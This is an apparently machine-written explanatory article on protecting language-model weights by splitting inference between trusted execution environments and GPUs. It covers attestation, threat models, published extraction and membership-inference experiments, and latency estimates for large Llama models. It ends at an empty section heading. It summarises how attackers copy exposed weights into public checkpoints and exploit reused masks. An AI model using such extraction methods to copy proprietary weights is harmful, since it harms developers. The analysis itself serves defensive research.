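# Can splitting a model between secure hardware and ordinary chips protect large language models and frontier weights?

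## Secure hardware, split models and the people who might copy the weights

TEE-shielded partitioning runs a neural network on a computer whose owner should be able to use the network but not copy it. Most of the value of a large language model lies in its weights, the billions of numbers adjusted in training, and anyone who obtains them can run the model without its developer. Partitioning keeps either a small part of the model or a set of secret keys inside a protected area of the processor, called the trusted execution environment (TEE). Without the protected keys, the rest of the model gives wrong answers. A graphics processor (GPU) or similar chip outside the TEE does most of the arithmetic. Researchers call this chip an untrusted accelerator because the machine's owner can read its memory and traffic.

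The simplest protection is to keep the weights on the developer's own servers. Saini, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise*, list three reasons models are run elsewhere. Companies with confidential data want the model on their own premises. Cars and robots cannot depend on a distant server for a quick reply, and phones now contain chips fast enough to run models locally. In each case, a model worth millions of dollars ends up on hardware its developer does not manage.

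Researchers have tested partitioning mostly on image classifiers and on language models of at most a few billion parameters. How far their results hold for much larger models, trained from scratch at far greater cost, depends on the kind of TEE, what the attacker can access, and what is secret about the weights.

### Trusted execution environments

Encryption protects data on a disk or crossing a network, but a processor normally needs data unencrypted to compute on it, and whoever administers the machine can read it then. *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2022), from the Confidential Computing Consortium, defines a trusted execution environment (TEE) as one that gives some assurance that outsiders cannot view or change the data in use inside it, or change the code that runs there. The consortium is an association of chip makers, cloud providers and software developers, and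 it counts the operating system, the system administrators and the owner of the infrastructure as possible outsiders. Traditional security models trust the owner, but a developer who sends weights to somebody else's machine needs protection from the owner above all.

TEEs differ in how much they isolate. Many phones rely on TrustZone, which Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2021) describes as two "worlds" on one processor. The normal world runs a full operating system and its apps. The trusted world runs a much smaller set of programs for jobs such as managing keys, and the hardware prevents normal-world software from accessing the trusted world's memory. There is only one trusted world, and according to Linaro, which works on software for Arm chips, the platform vendor typically owns it. A model developer who wants to put code there will usually need an agreement with the phone or chip maker.

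Intel's SGX isolates part of an application. The programmer moves the code that handles secrets into an enclave, a protected region of the application's memory, and leaves the rest outside. Intel advises developers to keep enclaves small, because a large one with a complicated interface gives an attacker more to target. Partitioning a neural network applies the same approach to weights. *TEESlice* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares it to the way ordinary software keeps its private keys in the enclave and runs everything else outside it. But a private key is short and easy to separate from the program around it, and it isn't obvious that a neural network contains any comparably compact secret.

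A confidential virtual machine isolates far more, since it covers a whole simulated computer with its own operating system. A cloud server runs many virtual machines under a program called the hypervisor, which can ordinarily read all their memory. Intel's version, TDX, encrypts the memory of each protected machine with a key that the hardware manages. According to Intel, even the most privileged software outside the machine can then neither inspect nor modify that memory. AMD introduced this kind of memory encryption in 2016. Its later SEV-SNP, described in a white paper (AMD, 2020), also guarantees that a virtual machine reading one of its private memory pages gets either the value it last wrote there or an error. Without that guarantee, a hostile hypervisor could slip old data back into memory.

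Arm's equivalent for protected virtual machines is the Confidential Compute Architecture (CCA), whose isolated environments are called Realms. The hypervisor still controls how much memory a Realm gets and when it runs, and can prevent it from running at all, but it cannot read the Realm's contents. One difference from TrustZone, according to Arm's *Learn the architecture* (2023), is that chip and device makers own TrustZone's trusted applications, whereas Realms are for general developers who have no business relationship with those companies.

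Product descriptions can blur these differences because all of these technologies are called "confidential". The Confidential Computing Consortium's *Common Terminology for Confidential Computing* (2022) reserves "confidential virtual machine" for a machine that runs entirely inside a TEE. A "virtual machine with a confidential library" protects only the library.

A confidential virtual machine does not automatically protect an attached GPU. AMD's threat model for SEV-SNP treats every device on the PCI bus, which graphics cards use, as potentially malicious. Some expensive data-centre GPUs now have their own protected mode and can run a whole model in it, but Li and colleagues point out that cheaper cards lack this mode. With a cheaper card, the developer can either run the whole network on the processor inside the TEE, which by their figures can be up to fifty times slower, or split it between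 the TEE and the GPU.

Before sending anything secret, the developer also needs to know that the distant machine really contains a TEE and not a simulation of one. Attestation is the procedure for finding out, and the Confidential Computing Consortium gives a typical sequence:

1. The checking party, the verifier, opens a secure channel to the machine and sends it a challenge.
2. The machine passes the challenge to a trusted hardware component.
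3. That component gathers evidence about the software and data on the machine and signs the evidence together with the challenge.
4. The verifier checks the signature, compares the evidence with values it already trusts, and confirms that its own challenge is in the reply, which rules out a recording of an earlier one.

The developer releases the weights, or the key that decrypts them, only after verifying the hardware's signed description of the machine. The description applies to the moment of signing, and it can't be trusted unless the hardware's signing key stays secret. If someone extracts the key, verifiers can stop accepting its signatures. That repairs the damage for many uses, but it does little for a developer who has already sent weights to an impostor, since nobody can recall a copied file.

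### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all large language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same structure. Text enters a layer as a table of numbers with one row for each token (a word or part of a word). The layer first normalises the rows, rescaling them to a standard range, and then multiplies the table by three weight matrices to produce tables called queries, keys and values. It multiplies the queries by the keys to score how relevant each token is to each other token, and uses the scores to mix the values. It then multiplies the mixture by a fourth weight matrix, the output projection. The second half of the layer, the feed-forward network, widens the table with another weight matrix, applies a simple function called an activation to each number, and narrows the table with one more matrix.

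*Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) sorts these steps by whether they carry proprietary weights and whether they account for most of the arithmetic.

| Step | Carries the developer's weights? | Cost | Usual place in a split model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query, key, value and output projections; feed-forward matrices | Yes | Heavy | Untrusted accelerator, in disguise |
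| Products between tokens in attention | No | Grows with the square of the text's length | Untrusted accelerator |
| Normalisation, activation, residual additions (adding a step's input back to its output) | Few or none | Light | TEE |

Let *X* be the table of numbers, with *m* tokens and *n* numbers for each, and let *W* be a weight matrix with *n* rows and *n* columns. Computing *XW* takes about *m* × *n*² multiplications, whereas rescaling every entry of *X* once takes *m* × *n*. When *n* is 4,096, a common width for a model of several billion parameters, the matrix product takes about four thousand times as much arithmetic, and *W* holds nearly 17 million weights.

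This arithmetic makes splitting attractive but also difficult. In ordinary software, the part that must stay secret needs little computation, and anyone may see the part that does the heavy computation. In a transformer, the secret matrices are also the ones that need the accelerator.

According to Saini and colleagues, early systems kept the layers that seemed most sensitive inside the TEE and sent the rest to the accelerator unchanged. Later systems use weight obfuscation, which disguises the large matrices with secret operations, such as shuffling the columns, and sends them all to the accelerator. Zhou and colleagues write the disguised matrix as *W̃*. The accelerator computes *XW̃*, and the TEE uses its knowledge of the secret operations to convert the result to *XW*. This conversion has to take much less computation than the original multiplication, or the TEE might as well do the multiplication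 itself.

Designs differ a good deal in how much they keep inside the TEE. In TransLinkGuard, which Saini and colleagues examine on a Llama layer, the accelerator computes attention and the first half of the feed-forward network on shuffled weights. Before the layer's last matrix multiplication, the TEE adds random numbers (a mask) to the data and shuffles it. The accelerator then does the multiplication, and the TEE removes the effect of the mask from the result.

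### Four attackers

Much of the disagreement over whether a shield "works" comes from different assumptions about who is attacking it.

A phone's owner has the device in hand for years and can replace the operating system, record everything that passes between the TEE and the accelerator, and query the model all day. Zhou and colleagues analyse an attacker of this kind, who lets the protocol run correctly but stores each disguised version of the weights that the TEE releases, including the new versions that appear when the TEE changes its keys. Saini and colleagues assume a stronger attacker, who may also alter the traffic and knows the full design of the protection apart from the secret keys. Few phone owners have the skill for any of this, but if a developer ships the same weights to a million phones, one skilled owner is enough to copy them.

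An administrator who runs a server in the customer's own building has the same control over its software as the phone's owner, through the host's operating system and hypervisor, and also has physical access to the machine. The Confidential Computing Consortium expects confidential computing to withstand what it calls basic physical attacks, which include removing chilled memory chips to read their contents, monitoring the bus, and plugging a hostile device into a port. The administrator could attempt any of these while alone with the server.

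A cloud partner's staff fall into two groups. Engineers who operate the hypervisor remotely may never see the machine, and confidential virtual machines are well suited to protecting against them. AMD cites customers who want to shield their work from the cloud administrator, and Intel states that cloud providers and operators cannot read data in a protected virtual machine's memory. Technicians who replace parts in the racks have less software access but can touch the board.

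A state with physical access can take the machine to a laboratory and keep it there. The Confidential Computing Consortium excludes tampering at the factory and long, invasive attacks, such as scraping a chip open or probing it with an electron microscope, from the scope of confidential computing. It says the aim is to make theft from a running TEE not "economically or logically viable", but concedes that nation states and some academic institutions may weigh the costs differently, which is a major limitation for weights that a government badly wants.

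A determined administrator with a server in the next room, like a state, can use attacks that a vendor doesn't promise to stop, because the administrator has physical access to the motherboard. AMD excludes attacks that tamper with the memory bus while the virtual machine is running, on the ground that they are very complex and need considerable local access. When researchers reported a method of compromising SEV-SNP that required physical access to the motherboard, AMD replied in *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* that it planned no mitigation because the attack lay outside its published threat model.

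Research on split models mostly excludes such attacks. Li and colleagues exclude physical attacks and side channels, which are clues such as the time or electrical power that a computation uses. Saini and colleagues assume a TEE with neither weakness, and Zhou and colleagues leave side channels out of scope. Excluding these attacks is a reasonable way to isolate the flaws of splitting itself. But when one of these studies finds a scheme secure, the finding covers only attackers who control all the software and the accelerator and do not attack the protected chip.

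### Exact copies, surrogates and the black-box baseline

Researchers distinguish an exact copy of the weights from a surrogate model, which the attacker builds to behave like the protected one. Zhou and colleagues count an attack as successful if the surrogate's accuracy on a chosen task comes within a small tolerance of the protected model's, even if none of the weights match. Saini and colleagues consider an attacker who tries to recover the secret keys and reconstruct the original model in full.

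For a model with one job, such as sorting medical images, a good surrogate is about as damaging as an exact copy. The difference matters more for a general-purpose language model, because a surrogate that matches it on one benchmark may lack most of its other abilities. A low score for surrogates on a narrow task is therefore weak evidence that the weights are safe, and a high score does not show that the attacker has the whole model.

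No shield can stop a legitimate user from asking the model questions and training an imitation on the answers, so the standard of comparison is a black-box baseline in which the TEE hides every weight and the attacker sees only outputs. Li and colleagues treat this baseline as the upper bound on what splitting can achieve, and a split design aims to match it. By their account, an attacker who can see the weights needs a negligible number of queries, while one who sees only outputs usually needs tens of thousands and still gets a less accurate model.

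The black-box baseline depends on what the model returns and how many queries the attacker can make. Their version returns only a label, such as "cat", and limits the attacker to queries amounting to less than 1% of the training data. A language model returns whole paragraphs, which reveal more per query, and a phone's owner has no natural limit on how many questions they can ask. A shield may therefore match the black-box baseline and still let a patient attacker imitate the model by querying it.

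### Two kinds of secret

In most research on splitting, the protected model is a private fine-tune, made by training a public checkpoint (weights that anyone can download) further on private data. The attacker in Zhou and colleagues' study identifies the public checkpoint and uses it as a guide. If *W*ₚ is a public matrix and *W* the private one, the secret is only the difference *W* − *W*ₚ, which is often small after fine-tuning. If a disguised matrix still resembles the public one, the attacker can use the resemblance to work out how it was disguised.

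The defender can also use this fact. Li and colleagues leave the public weights unprotected, since they reveal nothing new. They put the private knowledge into small added pieces that run inside the TEE, so the secret is compact, like a private key.

A model trained from scratch and never published has no public checkpoint for an attacker to compare the disguised matrices with, which removes the starting point of many known attacks. But every weight is now secret, so the defender cannot safely hand most of them to the accelerator unprotected. The lack of a public checkpoint does not guarantee safety either. Saini and colleagues note that earlier attacks on the protocols of split models typically needed a known public model. Their attack does not need one, because it exploits the algebra of masks that a TEE repeatedly builds from the same few random components.

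## What experiments on small image models found

### DarkneTZ and the last layer

Researchers built the first split models mainly to protect people's data, not model weights. The three oldest systems in the survey by Li and colleagues, from 2018 and 2019, hid a user's picture from the cloud server that was classifying it. *DarkneTZ* (Mo, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2020) moved the idea to the user's own device, where the device's owner becomes the possible attacker. Its main aim was to protect the people whose data had trained the model from membership inference attacks, which try to work out whether a particular record, such as one person's photograph, was in the training data. These attacks can succeed because a network keeps traces of its training examples.

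DarkneTZ runs the last layers of an image classifier inside Arm's TrustZone. Earlier studies had found that a network's first layers learn general features such as colours, while its last layers learn task-specific details and reveal more about the training images. The ordinary operating system runs the earlier layers and passes the result through shared memory to a trusted program. That program decrypts the remaining layers with a key held in TrustZone, runs them, and returns the prediction.

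Mo and colleagues tried this on a HiKey 960, a development board with 16 MiB of secure memory. Hiding only the output layer added about 3% to the processor time of a prediction, and they report that the attacker then did no better than random guessing. They also report that filling the secure memory with protected layers added up to 10% overhead in training. But for a single prediction, doing so multiplied the processor time by as much as ten, which they attribute mostly to starting the trusted program from scratch.

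In six larger networks, of 4 to 159 MB, the protected "last layer" consisted of the step that turns final scores into probabilities and the calculation of the training error. Protecting these steps added less than 2% overhead, but they contain no trained weights. Hiding them may hinder a membership attack, but it does not stop the owner from copying the weights. Mo and colleagues did not test copying, and their membership attacker studied the exposed layers without trying to rebuild the hidden ones.

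### Five ways of choosing what to hide

Zhang, Gong and colleagues gave the attacker that extra step in *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023), presented at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024. They collected 15 published schemes and dropped five. Three could not protect a model from copying, one needed two TEEs that check each other, and one lost too much accuracy. They grouped the other ten by what goes into the TEE and implemented one scheme from each group.

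DarkneTZ represents the schemes that shield deep layers, those near the output. Serdab shields shallow layers, those near the input, because an attacker can reconstruct the user's picture from their outputs. Magnitude keeps the largest weights in the TEE because adding noise to a few of a network's weights makes its accuracy collapse. SOTER shields randomly chosen intermediate layers and multiplies the rest by a secret number. ShadowNet keeps the non-linear layers (the activations) in the TEE and sends disguised versions of the large weight matrices to the accelerator.

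Only Magnitude, SOTER and ShadowNet were designed to stop model theft. Serdab, which failed to stop it, was designed to hide the user's input. The comparison is still useful to developers who want to know whether hiding a few layers for another reason also protects the weights.

The experiments attacked five image classifiers: AlexNet, ResNet18, ResNet34, VGG16 and VGG19. All are convolutional networks, whose main layers slide small grids of weights, called filters, across a picture. The researchers started from public checkpoints and trained each model further on one of four datasets. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 contain tiny pictures in 10 and 100 classes, STL10 has ten classes of objects and animals, and UTKFace has faces sorted into four racial categories. Li and colleagues completed an extended version of the study in November 2024, which gives the main results for all 20 combinations of model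 and dataset.

The attacker works out the network's architecture and downloads a public network that matches it. The attacker then copies into it any private weights that the accelerator holds unprotected, leaving public weights only in the parts that the TEE hides. Against ShadowNet, the attacker first uses the public network to undo the disguise on the private weights. Next, the attacker queries the protected model and trains the patched network on the labels it returns. The limit of 1% of the training data allows fewer than 500 pictures on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. For membership inference, the attacker examines the finished copy, where every number is visible.

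One reference point for the results is a model with no protection, which the attacker takes whole. The other is the black-box baseline, in which the attacker has the same public checkpoint and query budget but none of the private weights. The table gives each attack's average accuracy as a multiple of that baseline, using figures from Li and colleagues.

| What the TEE shields | Scheme and setting | Accuracy of the stolen copy | Accuracy of membership inference |
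|---|---|---|---|
| Everything (black-box baseline) | None | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Large weights | Magnitude, largest 1% | 3.85 | 1.25 |
| Shallow layers | Serdab, first four layers | 4.10 | 1.32 |
| Intermediate layers | SOTER, a random 20% of layers | 4.20 | 1.16 |
| Deep layers | DarkneTZ, last classification layer | 4.27 | 1.28 |
| Non-linear layers | ShadowNet, all activations | 4.56 | 1.36 |
| Nothing | None | 4.57 | 1.37 |

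An ideal shield would score 1.00 in both columns. Against copying, all five schemes score much closer to an unprotected model than to the ideal. Against membership inference, SOTER scores slightly closer to the ideal, and the other four score closer to an unprotected model. ShadowNet scores almost the same as an unprotected model in both columns.

The multiples depend on how well the black-box attacker does. On CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, random guessing is right 10% of the time. The black-box copy of VGG19 reached 10.90%, so it had learned almost nothing from a few hundred queries. An attacker who could make more queries would raise the baseline and shrink every multiple in the table. On UTKFace, which has four classes, the black-box copies score 45% to 49%, so even a fully stolen model is only about twice as accurate. Membership inference has two possible answers and a baseline of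 50%, so 1.37 means the attacker was right about 68% of the time.

### ResNet18 on CIFAR-100

For example, the unprotected ResNet18 labels 81.63% of the CIFAR-100 test images correctly, so a thief gets that accuracy when nothing is hidden. The black-box copy labels 15.41% correctly. A perfect shield would therefore lower the thief's accuracy by about 66 percentage points.

DarkneTZ worked best, bringing the stolen copy down to 70.11%, about a sixth of the way to the baseline. The copy reached 74.84% against Magnitude, 78.01% against Serdab, 78.51% against ShadowNet and 79.28% against SOTER. On this network, at least, hiding more layers did not guarantee better protection, since SOTER hides a fifth of the layers and DarkneTZ hides only one.

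For membership inference, the attacker was right 82.75% of the time without protection and 81.10% of the time against DarkneTZ. Mo and colleagues had reported results no better than random guessing, but their attacker had to work with the exposed layers of a network whose output was hidden. The attacker in the later study builds a complete substitute model and uses its confidence scores. Magnitude gave the best protection here, at 67.55%, followed by SOTER at 76.31%. SOTER had the lowest membership figure in 13 of the 20 cases, so a scheme that prevents copying poorly can still be relatively good at hiding who was in the training data.

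These membership figures come from networks that had memorised a great deal. According to an appendix by Zhang and colleagues, the ResNet18 used in this part of the study labelled 99.99% of its CIFAR-100 training pictures correctly but only 61.69% of new ones. Such a gap makes training examples easy to recognise, so the attack would probably have worked less well on a model that had memorised less.

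### No fixed share of the network was enough

The obvious response is to put more of the network in the TEE. Li and colleagues treat this as an optimisation problem. Let *C* be a setting of a scheme, such as "shield the last three layers". Its cost, *Utility*(*C*), is the percentage of the network's multiplications and additions that take place inside the TEE. Its risk, *Security*(*C*), is how well an attack does, and *Security*_black is how well the same attack does when everything is hidden. For a tolerance Δ, the best setting is

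*C*\* = the *C* with the lowest *Utility*(*C*) such that |*Security*(*C*) − *Security*_black| < Δ.

The researchers varied the settings of four schemes (ShadowNet has none to vary) and found that *C*\* changed unpredictably with the model and dataset, so a developer can't look it up once and apply it to any model. For ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, stopping theft required running 94.71% of the arithmetic in the TEE with the large-weights method and 100% with the other three, so the developer might as well put the whole network there. For AlexNet, shielding deep layers also required 100% on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 but only 39.44% on STL10 and UTKFace. For ResNet34, the large-weights method required 5.22% on UTKFace, 20.35% on CIFAR-10, 94.96% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on STL10.

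Some of this unevenness comes from the method. The researchers tried only eight settings for the large-weights scheme, with none between 90% and 100% of the weights, so the true requirement could be somewhat lower where they reported 100%. But testing more settings would not close the gap between 5% and 95%.

On average across the 20 cases, reducing theft to the baseline required running between 82% and 97% of the arithmetic in the TEE, depending on the scheme. Li and colleagues take a TEE to be about thirty times slower than a GPU. At that ratio, keeping 82% of the work in the TEE saves only about a sixth of the time needed to run everything there, before counting the time spent moving data. Shielding deep layers stopped membership inference with an average of only 21% of the arithmetic in the TEE.

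The defences had a few successes. Magnitude's standard setting, which hides 1% of the weights, held the copy of ResNet34 to 14.31% on CIFAR-10, against a baseline of 12.07%. On UTKFace it matched the baseline. These two results contradict Li and colleagues' claim that even the best scheme in each case stayed well above the baseline. But the same setting let the attacker reach 89.92% with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. A developer would have to attack each model to know which result to expect.

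Li and colleagues attribute this weakness to the order of the steps. In all of these schemes, the developer trains the whole model on private data before deciding which part to hide. This training changes every layer, so each layer *i* has a secret difference *D*ᵢ between its private weights, *W*ᵢ, and the public ones, *P*ᵢ. Shielding layer *k* hides *D*ₖ but leaves all the other differences on the accelerator. The attacker can substitute *P*ₖ, from the public checkpoint, for *W*ₖ and then use a few hundred queries to correct the difference.

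If this explanation is right, looking for the most sensitive layer is a mistake, because the secret is spread through the whole network. The explanation may also account for why the share of the model that needed protection varied so much, since different datasets change different layers by different amounts, although the researchers did not measure those changes directly. Their own remedy, TEESlice, splits the model before the private training instead of after it, and attacks on it came close to the baseline, as the explanation predicts.

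### A development board and a desktop, but no phone

Much of this work is about models on phones, but none of the timings come from a phone. Mo and colleagues used a real TrustZone environment on a board they considered comparable to a phone's hardware. To prevent overheating, they held the board's four faster cores at 903 MHz, well below their usual 2,362 MHz. The exposed layers ran under the ordinary operating system on the same processor as the hidden layers, so the experiment did not measure the overhead of passing data between a TEE and a separate accelerator.

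Zhang and colleagues based most of their comparison on the share of arithmetic each scheme ran inside the enclave, which doesn't depend on the hardware. To check this measure on a real TEE, they ran three of the schemes on Intel's SGX and found that running time rose steadily with that share. Their full prototype ran on a desktop with an Intel Core i7-8700 processor and an Nvidia GTX 1080 graphics card. ResNet18 processed 7.67 pictures a second when run entirely inside SGX, compared with 288.56 on the unprotected GPU. They wanted at least 30 for real-time use.

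In the desktop prototype, which runs TEESlice, moving data between the enclave and the GPU took 35.61% of the running time, while the GPU's own calculations took 2.84%. The share of arithmetic done in the TEE therefore doesn't determine speed on its own, and two schemes with the same share can differ a good deal if one moves data across the boundary more often. The prototype also needed between 32 and 64 MB inside the enclave, about two to four times the secure memory on the HiKey board, which is a further obstacle to applying these results to phones.

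### Which findings hold for a fine-tuned language model

The attack depends most on a public checkpoint, which also exists for any language model fine-tuned from public weights. An attacker can copy exposed weights into the public version of a transformer as easily as into the public version of ResNet18, and the argument about *P*ᵢ and *D*ᵢ is not specific to image models. If fine-tuning has changed every layer, a scheme that hides a few layers and leaves the others readable should leak in the same way. The argument does not apply to TEESlice, whose exposed weights are all public.

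There is little direct evidence on language models. The extended paper has a section on large language models, but its experiments use vision transformers, which have a similar architecture but classify images. Li and colleagues also tested BART, a small language model, on three text-classification tasks. In classifying sentences as positive or negative, the unprotected model scored 92.55% and the black-box copy 50.92%, which is close to chance. An attacker would therefore gain a lot by stealing the model. But the researchers tested only TEESlice on BART, not the five older schemes, so the expectation that those would fail on language models is inferred from the mechanism rather than measured.

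The assumption that an attacker sees only labels fits chatbots poorly. Zhang and colleagues supported it by checking 24 popular Android apps for tasks such as face recognition and card scanning, and all 24 returned only a final label. A chatbot's written answers reveal more, which should raise the black-box baseline closer to what an attacker achieves with the exposed weights. The multiples of 3.85 to 4.56 would then probably shrink, but only because the baseline had risen, and the exposed weights would be no less useful to a thief. Even with labels alone, the multiple for BART was about 1.45 (an average of 81.46% unprotected against 56.05% for the black-box copy), partly because BART's tasks have so few possible answers.

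Other findings depend on how convolutional networks are built. The arithmetic in a convolutional layer grows with the width and height of its input, so two layers with the same number of weights can need very different amounts of it. This affects every percentage in the search for *C*\*. A transformer's layers all need about the same amount of arithmetic, so hiding a tenth of them puts about a tenth of the arithmetic in the TEE. A developer could therefore predict more easily how much arithmetic shielding would add to the TEE, but not how much protection it would give. The five image classifiers also have no step like the one in which a transformer multiplies values computed from different tokens, so the experiments could not test whether a split model can hide that step.

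Size is the hardest condition to judge, because all five networks are tiny by current standards. The study does test size in a small way, since ResNet34 is a deeper version of ResNet18 and VGG19 a deeper version of VGG16. Going from ResNet18 to ResNet34 cut the share of arithmetic needed by the large-weights method from 100% to about 20% on CIFAR-10, but the share stayed near 95% on CIFAR-100. These two closely related networks show no consistent trend, so it would be rash to extend the percentages to a model thousands of times larger. It is also unclear how many queries an attacker would need to repair a hidden transformer layer, which can hold tens of millions of weights. The public checkpoint provides a good first guess, but a few hundred queries have been shown to be enough only for networks that sort small pictures into at most 100 classes.

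## Memory and speed when a model grows from millions to a trillion parameters

A small image network can fit entirely inside a phone's TEE. Abdollahi, Maheri and colleagues (2025) tested a 44 MB version of ResNet18 in *An Early Experience with Confidential Computing Architecture for On-Device Model Protection*. Saini and colleagues put TrustZone's secure memory at 16 to 64 MB. A phone with close to 64 MB could hold nearly all of ResNet18 in secure memory, leaving an attacker almost nothing to copy.

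Language models are far too large for this. In the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, the last matrix in one layer's feed-forward network has 14,336 rows and 4,096 columns. Its 59 million weights take up about 112 MB at 16 bits each, two and a half times as much as all of ResNet18. The same layer has two more feed-forward matrices of that size, and the model has 32 layers. Masking doubles the memory needed for the one matrix to 224 MB, because it works on whole numbers and the TEE has to convert each weight to a 32-bit integer. The corresponding matrix in the 405-billion-parameter model takes up about 3.25 GB as 32-bit integers.

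Some TEEs have more memory than TrustZone. Intel's SGX offers about 128 MB on personal computers but gigabytes on newer servers. Confidential virtual machines also have gigabytes, and *Communication-Efficient Verifiable Attention for LLM Inference* (2026) notes that this makes them more suitable for large models. At 16 bits per weight, the smaller Llama needs about 16 GB and the larger one about 810 GB. Saini and colleagues consider processor speed the main bottleneck on server TEEs.

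### The time to multiply inside a TEE

In designs such as TransLinkGuard, the TEE needs the large matrix because of the mask. Leaving the shuffling aside, the GPU receives the data *a* with a mask *m* added and returns (*a* + *m*)*W* = *aW* + *mW*. To recover *aW*, the TEE has to subtract *mW*. If it draws a new mask every time, it has to calculate *mW* itself. Saini and colleagues estimate the time this takes for one token in one layer as

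*T* = (*s*/*B* + 2/*F*) × *d*_in × *d*_out

where *d*_in and *d*_out are the matrix's numbers of rows and columns, *s* is the number of bytes per weight, *B* is the number of bytes the TEE can read from memory each second, and *F* is the number of arithmetic operations it can do each second. The first term is the time to copy the matrix into the TEE. The second is the time for one multiplication and one addition per weight.

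Calculating *mW* takes as much work as calculating *aW*, so a TEE that uses fresh masks gains nothing by sending this matrix to the GPU. By the model's published dimensions, the matrix holds about 27% of a layer's weights, so about that share of the arithmetic on weights stays on the TEE's slow processor, even though the design is supposed to offload it.

On the smaller Llama, Saini and colleagues found that the arithmetic alone took more than 70 milliseconds a layer, or over 2 seconds a token. The corresponding matrix in the 405-billion-parameter model is about 15 times larger, so each layer would take about one second. They conclude that a token could take up to 32 seconds, but they seem to have used the smaller model's layer count. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) lists 126 layers for the largest model, so a token would take about 126 seconds.

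| Llama 3 model | Layers | One feed-forward matrix (32-bit) | Time per layer | Time per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 32 | 224 MB | 0.07 s | 2.2 s |
| 70 billion | 80 | 896 MB | 0.28 s | 22 s |
| 405 billion | 126 | 3.25 GB | about 1 s | about 126 s |

The times for the 70-billion-parameter model scale up the measurement on the 8-billion-parameter one, and all the times leave out copying.

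These times depend heavily on the code. Saini and colleagues ran their benchmarks on a single processor thread, and 70 milliseconds a layer works out at about 1.7 billion operations a second. A program that used every core would be much faster. Copying time would then start to matter, because the TEE has to read all 126 of the largest model's matrices, about 410 GB, for each token. At an assumed 400 GB a second, reading alone would take about a second. A server could share each read among many users' tokens by processing them in one pass, which a phone with a single user can't do.

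They also timed a complete run of the smaller model, with the TEE on an Intel server processor and the rest on an Nvidia A100 GPU. With fresh masks, the first word of a reply to a 128-token prompt took 187 seconds to appear. The per-layer figure gives a rough estimate of about 287 seconds, which is higher than the measured time, perhaps because the code works more efficiently when it handles many tokens together. When the TEE instead combined a few masks whose effects it had calculated in advance, the wait fell to 3.61 seconds, which is a clear incentive to reuse masks.

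### Crossings between the TEE and the accelerator

Every exchange with the GPU adds delay. The GPU cannot access a confidential virtual machine's private memory, so the TEE first copies data into a shared area. The data then travels to the GPU over PCIe, the standard connection for graphics cards.

TransLinkGuard needs four transfers in each layer:

1. The GPU sends the result of the first half of the feed-forward network to the TEE.
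2. The TEE masks and shuffles it and sends it back.
3. The GPU multiplies it by the last matrix and returns the product.
4. The TEE removes the effect of the mask and sends the GPU the input for the next layer.

That makes 128 transfers per generated token for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 504 for the 405-billion-parameter one. The amount of data is modest, about 4.7 MB per token for the smaller model and 70 MB for the larger if each number takes 4 bytes. The difficulty is that the transfers have to happen one after another, since no layer can start until the previous one has finished.

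*SecureInfer* (Nayan, Zhang and Sun, 2025) timed such transfers on a desktop computer. Moving one table of numbers from the GPU to the processor took 0.2 to 0.3 milliseconds, while moving one from the enclave to the GPU took less than 0.01. Two of TransLinkGuard's four transfers per layer go from the GPU to the processor. If those timings held for a 126-layer model, these slower transfers would add 50 to 76 milliseconds per token, limiting each user to between 13 and 20 tokens a second even without counting computation time. On the 32-layer model they would add 13 to 19 milliseconds. The larger model's tables would take longer to move, so 50 to 76 milliseconds is probably too low.

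### SecureInfer's four layers

SecureInfer is one of the few split designs with published timings on a language model. Nayan and colleagues ran it with Intel SGX and an Nvidia RTX 4090 GPU, and compared it with running the model entirely on the GPU or entirely in the TEE.

| | All on the GPU | SecureInfer | All in the TEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 57 ms | 123 ms | 564 ms |
| Tokens per second | 17.40 | 8.44 | 1.81 |

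SecureInfer took 2.06 times as long as the unprotected GPU and was 4.7 times faster than the TEE alone. However, the paper describes a test setup with a customised LLaMA-2 of only four layers, compared with 32 in the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, although one of its tables gives timings for layers 1 to 31.

The protection added about 61 milliseconds per token, or roughly 15 milliseconds a layer if all of it came from the layers. At that rate, protection would add nearly half a second per token to a 32-layer version. But some of the overhead may not grow with the number of layers. SecureInfer used 4.6 times as much energy per token as the GPU alone with one layer, and 1.8 times as much with four. The extra energy roughly doubled while the number of layers quadrupled. Four layers are too few to show where the ratio would settle.

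The paper is also inconsistent about what the enclave does. According to the abstract, the GPU performs the large matrix multiplications on encrypted data, while the enclave handles the non-linear steps and some sensitive parts. A table instead places the large matrices in the enclave and the activation functions on the GPU. The speeds fit the abstract better, because an enclave that did nearly all the arithmetic could hardly be 4.7 times faster than a TEE that did all of it.

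### Why a fixed share of layers becomes more expensive

If a developer hides a tenth of a model's layers and leaves the rest on the accelerator, the hidden part, at 16 bits a weight, takes up about 1.6 GB in the 8-billion-parameter Llama and 81 GB in the largest Llama. At the speed Saini and colleagues measured, the arithmetic for these layers would take about one second per token in the small model and 48 seconds in the large one.

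The slowdown relative to an unprotected model also gets worse. If the TEE does a share *p* of the arithmetic and is *r* times slower than the accelerator, then

slowdown = (1 − *p*) + *p* × *r*

Li and colleagues assumed that a TEE is about thirty times slower than a GPU. With *p* = 0.1 and *r* = 30, the model takes 3.9 times as long to run as it would entirely on the GPU. But the largest Llama, at 16 bits a weight, needs at least ten GPUs with 80 GB each. If ten GPUs share the work perfectly, the TEE is 300 times slower than the group, and hiding the same tenth makes the model take about 31 times as long as it would on the GPUs alone. Adding GPUs speeds up only the exposed part, because the hidden part still runs on one processor.

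Designs that disguise the large matrices and keep only the light steps in the TEE scale much better. From the 8-billion-parameter model to the 405-billion-parameter model, the number of weights grows about fiftyfold, but the data entering and leaving the TEE grows only about fifteenfold. A matrix grows with the square of the layer's width, while the data for one token grows only in proportion to the width. The advantage of disguise over hiding whole layers therefore increases with model size, provided that the disguise is secure and the TEE can undo it efficiently, which it cannot do with fresh masks.

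### Whole language models on phone-class hardware

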